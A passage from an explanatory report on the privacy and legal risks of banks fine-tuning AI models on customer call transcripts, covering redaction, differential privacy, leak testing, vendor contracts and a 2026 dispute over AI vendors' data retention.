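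GovTech's *Mitigating Privacy Risks*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, goes further and describes artificial data that reproduces the patterns and correlations of a real population. To produce such data, a developer usually has to train a generator on the real records. The generator may memorise a rare call and reproduce it with a few words changed, so the same legal questions apply to the generator. A bank that pastes real calls into a vendor's chatbot and asks for similar ones has also disclosed the real calls.

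### Preparing real calls

A bank that decides it needs real calls should first reduce the number it holds. GovTech advises organisations to test whether each part of a dataset is necessary, drop what does not help the model, and destroy data once its original purpose has ended. Deleting recordings on schedule reduces the number that could leak or that the bank has to justify keeping.

OpenAI (2025) promoted its redaction tool, Privacy Filter, by citing its precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are personal. Confidentiality depends more on the miss rate, the share of personal items the tool fails to flag. A tool that flagged only the words after "my name is" might have excellent precision and still leave in details such as the mill, the hospital and the dialysis.

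Even a tool that misses few identifying details can leave many in a large dataset. If 100,000 calls contain 12 such details each and the tool finds 99 per cent of them, 12,000 remain. If the misses fall at random, about 11 per cent of the calls still contain at least one. In practice the misses probably cluster in calls with poor sound or unusual names, which affects fewer customers but exposes each of them more.

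The bank can estimate the share of calls with a missed detail by having staff read a random sample of redacted calls. If they read 500 and find no missed details, the true share could still be as high as 0.6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 600 calls in 100,000. The bank should also redact both sides of a conversation consistently, since masking only one side can make the model memorise more.

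Good redaction strengthens the argument that training is compatible with the reason for the call, removes health details that need a special justification, and may bring the text within *Source Informatics* if nobody can recognise the caller. If a vendor hosts the redaction software, however, the bank also needs permission to disclose the unredacted text to that vendor.

The bank should also remove duplicates, such as copies of one recording in two systems, agent notes that repeat the transcript, and training examples that restate the whole conversation after each turn.

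The bank might also exclude all calls that mention illness, bereavement or violence. This is safer than relying on redaction to remove every trace, but the model would then learn little about such calls unless the bank supplied invented ones.

If customers refuse or withdraw consent, the bank must remove their calls before training. To do this, it has to keep a code that links each transcript to a customer, so the data remains pseudonymised. A sensible order is to keep the key to these codes away from the training team, check the list of withdrawals immediately before each training run, and destroy the link in the final training copy. The bank can then no longer find a particular customer's transcript in that copy, which is acceptable only if the text is truly anonymous.

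### Differential privacy

Redaction software has to recognise a secret to remove it. Differential privacy instead limits how much a model can learn from any single record, whatever the record contains. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, give the standard definition:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D is the set of training calls, and D′ is the same set with one call added or removed. M is the training process, which includes random noise, so its result varies from run to run. S is a set of possible results, such as all the models that produce "dialysis" in response to the caller's name. The inequality must hold for every S and every such pair D and D′.

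Including the mortgage call can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it would be without the call, plus a small allowance δ. Because ε (epsilon) is an exponent, modest increases in it greatly weaken the guarantee. The table ignores δ. Its third column is for a result that would have a 1 in 10,000 chance without the call. Its last column is for an observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the caller is in the data.

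| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest possible chance of the result with the call | Most certain the observer could become that she was in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| 8 | about 2,980 | 30% | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | No limit | Over 99.99% |

These are upper limits on leakage. A model trained with ε = 8 may leak very little, but the bank would need tests to show it, because the guarantee alone allows for much more.

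The bank should also choose an allowance δ far smaller than one divided by the number of calls. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 1 in 100,000, but if the bank has 100,000 calls, a process that published one randomly chosen call in full would meet that limit.

Training with this guarantee changes the ordinary method by limiting each call's influence and adding random noise. For each call in a small batch, the software calculates how the parameters would have to move to lower the loss on that call, and shrinks any movement larger than a set limit to that limit. It then adds the movements together, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the parameters. If the limit is 1 and the unusual mortgage call would have moved the parameters by 8, the software cuts the call's influence to an eighth, and the noise obscures most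 of what remains. The model can still learn from the thousands of calls in which an agent politely offers to postpone a payment, because they all move the parameters in roughly the same direction.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further properties. First, privacy loss accumulates when a developer reuses the same data. Four quarterly runs at ε = 2 could add up to 8, although more exact accounting gives a lower figure. Second, nothing anyone later does to the finished model can weaken the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the calls. Redaction lacks this second property, since a neighbour who knows about the mill can undo it.

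### What counts as one record

Differential privacy protects a single record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence of 512 tokens. A ten-minute call might run to 2,000 tokens, or about four records, so the guarantee for the whole call would be much weaker than the stated ε suggests.

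Protection per conversation is likewise weaker than protection per customer, because a borrower in difficulty usually calls more than once. If she mentions the dialysis in five calls, a guarantee of ε = 1 per call becomes ε = 5 for the five together, and the factor rises from 2.7 to 148. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects single prompts, but it cites two earlier papers on protecting everything one user contributes. A bank should ask for that stronger form, which limits the combined influence of all a customer's calls. It usually reduces accuracy more, because a bank has fewer customers than calls and each customer is therefore harder to hide. Even then, the husband may have less protection than his wife, since he and his sister may also bank there and discuss his illness in their own calls.

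### The cost in quality

Ramesh and colleagues measured how the noise affects a model's accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on topics that emerged after its original training. They asked each version to write an article from a title, then used software to split the result into separate claims and check them against the real article.

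| Version of the model | Correct claims, new AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% | 52.1% |

On the AI topics, the model with ε = 8 did no better than the one that had never seen the articles, though the gap between them is small enough to be chance. Human readers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles at ε = 16. The private models made false statements about what they had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. On a hardship line, such a model could invent a rule about how many payments a borrower may postpone.

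The test was harder than a bank's task in one respect, because encyclopedia articles consist of facts, whereas a help-line model mainly needs to learn how agents respond, a pattern that recurs in thousands of calls. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact must appear several times in the training data before a privately trained model learns it, and at stricter privacy settings the model may not learn it even then. A bank could use private training for tone and procedure and have the model look up the rules in a searchable store.

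Better methods recover some of the loss. Sha and colleagues train only the layers that tolerate noise well. At ε = 5, this raised one small model's accuracy on standard language tests from 64.99 to 67.34 per cent, but they describe the remaining gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the noise during training. At ε = 0.5, it cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 30 per cent compared with existing methods. Lower perplexity does not necessarily make a model more useful, because Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one and still got more facts wrong.

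Legally, differential privacy is most useful against leaks and for showing a European regulator that a model is anonymous. It does not resolve an English customer's objection that the bank used her words for a new purpose. It also does not keep the calls from a vendor, because whoever runs the training sees the original text. *PrivTune* (2025) addresses that problem by splitting the work between the customer's device and the vendor's cloud and adding noise to protect what the customer sends. Stronger protection lowers quality here too.

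### Testing before release

Before release, the bank can test the model with planted secrets and with prompts based on what a neighbour, relative or colleague would know. The planted calls should resemble real ones, and some should be repeated while others appear once. The bank should decide in advance what result would stop the release, because a team that has built a useful assistant will be tempted to explain away a bad score.

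Regulators have become more explicit about this risk. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists disclosure of training data through a model's output among the security risks of AI (EDPS, 2025). LeakPro, a project that develops tests for such leaks, argues in a flyer that European regulators accept some risk but expect quantitative evidence. LeakPro has an interest in that view, but the European Data Protection Board's test for whether a model is anonymous points the same way.

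### Limiting access and deleting calls

The bank can make extraction harder by limiting what the model returns and to whom. A service that returns only text, without token probabilities, blocks the attack that worked on the booking assistant. For a customer assistant, the bank can require a login and slow down anyone who sends hundreds of similar questions. It can restrict an internal assistant to the hardship team, which would keep out most colleagues who might know the caller socially. Output filters catch account numbers well but are unlikely to recognise a description of a family near a closed mill.

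Deletion is much harder after training. If the caller withdraws consent, the reliable remedy is to fine-tune the original model again without her call. Fine-tuning is cheap enough for a bank to do this every month, so the next run would leave out any withdrawn call. The bank would need a record of which calls were used to train each version. That record would also help if a regulator ordered the bank to destroy a model, as South Korea's regulator ordered Alipay to do.

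Regular retraining weakens differential privacy, however, because the privacy loss can accumulate. Twelve monthly runs at ε = 1 could give a total ε of 12 for a call that stayed in the data all year. Anyone who kept the old model could also compare it with the new one to look for signs of a deleted call, so the bank should withdraw old versions from every system that uses them.

### What Singapore's industry handbooks recommend

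In March 2026, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook for financial institutions that draws on more than thirty uses of generative AI at member banks, including software that transcribes customer calls. The association considers fine-tuning expensive, complex and best suited to the riskiest uses. It advises banks that fine-tune a model to compare the new version with the old before accepting it. Its controls against leaks include masking personal information, screening outputs before users see them, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The harms it wants testers to look for include breaches involving personal information.

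The handbook leaves out much of what a bank would need to train a model on customer calls. The association excluded data leakage and third-party accountability, and suggested that its committees on cybersecurity and third parties deal with those risks. It also excluded training data, which it regarded as mostly under the control of the companies that develop the models. That is true of a model's original training, but a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own calls chooses every example. One of the handbook's controls encourages banks to use customer feedback for further fine-tuning, which could bring confidential conversations back into training unless the bank redacts the feedback as carefully as the calls.

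The other publication is a toolkit from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a consortium of institutions. According to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, its main handbook covers oversight, risk management, controls over an AI system's life cycle, and the skills and resources these require. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) adds that institutions should identify where they use AI and keep an inventory. A bank that trains on calls could use the inventory to record the source of each model's data, the permission for using it and the date of the last check for withdrawals. Neither publication is binding or creates an exception to bank secrecy.

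### What a vendor contract should settle

A contract cannot replace the customer's permission where the law requires it, but it helps the bank show that a vendor acts only on the bank's behalf. That matters for the Swiss agent argument, Singapore's outsourcing exception and Regulation P in the United States.

A no-training clause should cover redacted copies, summaries and usage statistics as well as the original transcripts. If it mentions only "customer content", the vendor may think it is free to train on the rest. The bank should also decide who on its staff can grant an exception, so that an employee cannot opt in by changing a setting.

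When the vendor tunes a model for the bank, the contract must cover the resulting parameters, since these may retain parts of calls. The bank can insist on owning them, but ownership has limited practical value if the vendor trained a small set of additional parameters that work only with its own model. It matters more that the vendor does not use the parameters for anyone else or merge them into a shared model, and that it deletes them along with the transcripts when the contract ends.

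The bank also needs to know which companies receive the data, since this can differ even for the same model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Anthropic is the data processor (the company that handles data on the customer's behalf) when a customer connects to it directly. For customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon is the processor. A clause that binds one company may not bind the other. The contract should require the vendor to impose the same limits on its subcontractors. It should also give the bank access to training records, because an audit of office security would not show which data went into a model.

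Sha and colleagues note that vendors often offer their newest models for use but not for fine-tuning. A bank may therefore have to put customers' words in prompts if it wants the strongest model, or run an open model itself if it wants to fine-tune.

### The 2026 dispute over retention

The main question about prompts is how long the vendor keeps them. Before June 2026, many businesses had zero data retention agreements with Anthropic. On 9 June the company began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days when customers used its strongest models, Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says customers who used the models through Bedrock had to agree to share data with the model's provider.

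Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores conversations because some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers can see them through a controlled process, such as when automated systems flag possible harm, and a log records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

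Even this limited access matters for bank secrecy. A desperate borrower who talks about violence during a hardship call might trigger a flag, and a reviewer could then read everything else she said. Swiss banks must be nearly certain that information will not be disclosed to unauthorised people, or obtain a waiver. In Singapore, a bank would have to argue that checking for misuse is part of the service it outsourced and not something the vendor does for its own purposes.

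OpenAI used the dispute to attract customers. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it will not keep prompts or responses after processing them. It also previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across conversations stored on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem. The stated exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires companies to report. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers.

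Anthropic has since developed a similar arrangement in consultation with a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how a business can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and have its own staff review flagged ones. This removes Anthropic's human reviewers, which is the most important change for a Swiss or Singapore bank. Anthropic's software still analyses the conversations, so the arrangement may not satisfy a California court that treats analysis by a company's software as analysis by the company.

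The new system is arriving in phases from autumn 2026. Meanwhile, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers may use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for "their own internal business applications". This probably covers an assistant that suggests replies to agents, but may not cover one that talks to borrowers directly. Anthropic may change or withdraw the offer. Even with zero retention, the company keeps the results of its safety checks and may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse, according to an Anthropic help page.

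### Whether a vendor can learn without training

OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they do not train on business customers' data without permission. Anthropic adds that it never has and that it did not adopt the 30-day rule in order to train on the data. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many security experts accept this but still worry that vendors may learn from customers in less direct ways. In July the heads of Microsoft and Palantir warned businesses that AI labs could absorb their know-how, although their own companies sell competing AI products.

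The vendors collect metadata, which covers usage but not the conversations themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that OpenAI uses it to understand how customers use its services, and that Anthropic describes its own as aggregated and anonymised. Neither trains models on it. Metadata might show that a bank had greatly expanded its hardship service, which a competitor would like to know, but it would be unlikely to reveal one caller's story. The experts' concern therefore applies more to trade secrets than to customers' secrets, and none of the experts Forlini quotes offers evidence that either company has broken its promise.

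Some large firms have acted on the concern anyway, by demanding new guarantees or by reducing or ending their use of the models, according to The Information's September article *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*. Forlini found more businesses considering open models on systems they control. A bank that runs one avoids disclosing customer data to the AI vendor and can train the model in-house, but it gives up some capability and has to secure and run the model itself. Most large banks have not done this, since the ten largest US banks are Anthropic customers, according to PYMNTS.

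Requests for training data have met more resistance. In December, PYMNTS summarised a report by The Information that a major US financial services firm, a large utility and a business software company had each refused such requests. AI companies are now looking for ways to acquire industry expertise without firms sharing data directly. Because the refusals are about competition, a better price or a promise not to compete might persuade a bank to share data, but the bank would still need its customers' permission wherever secrecy law requires it.
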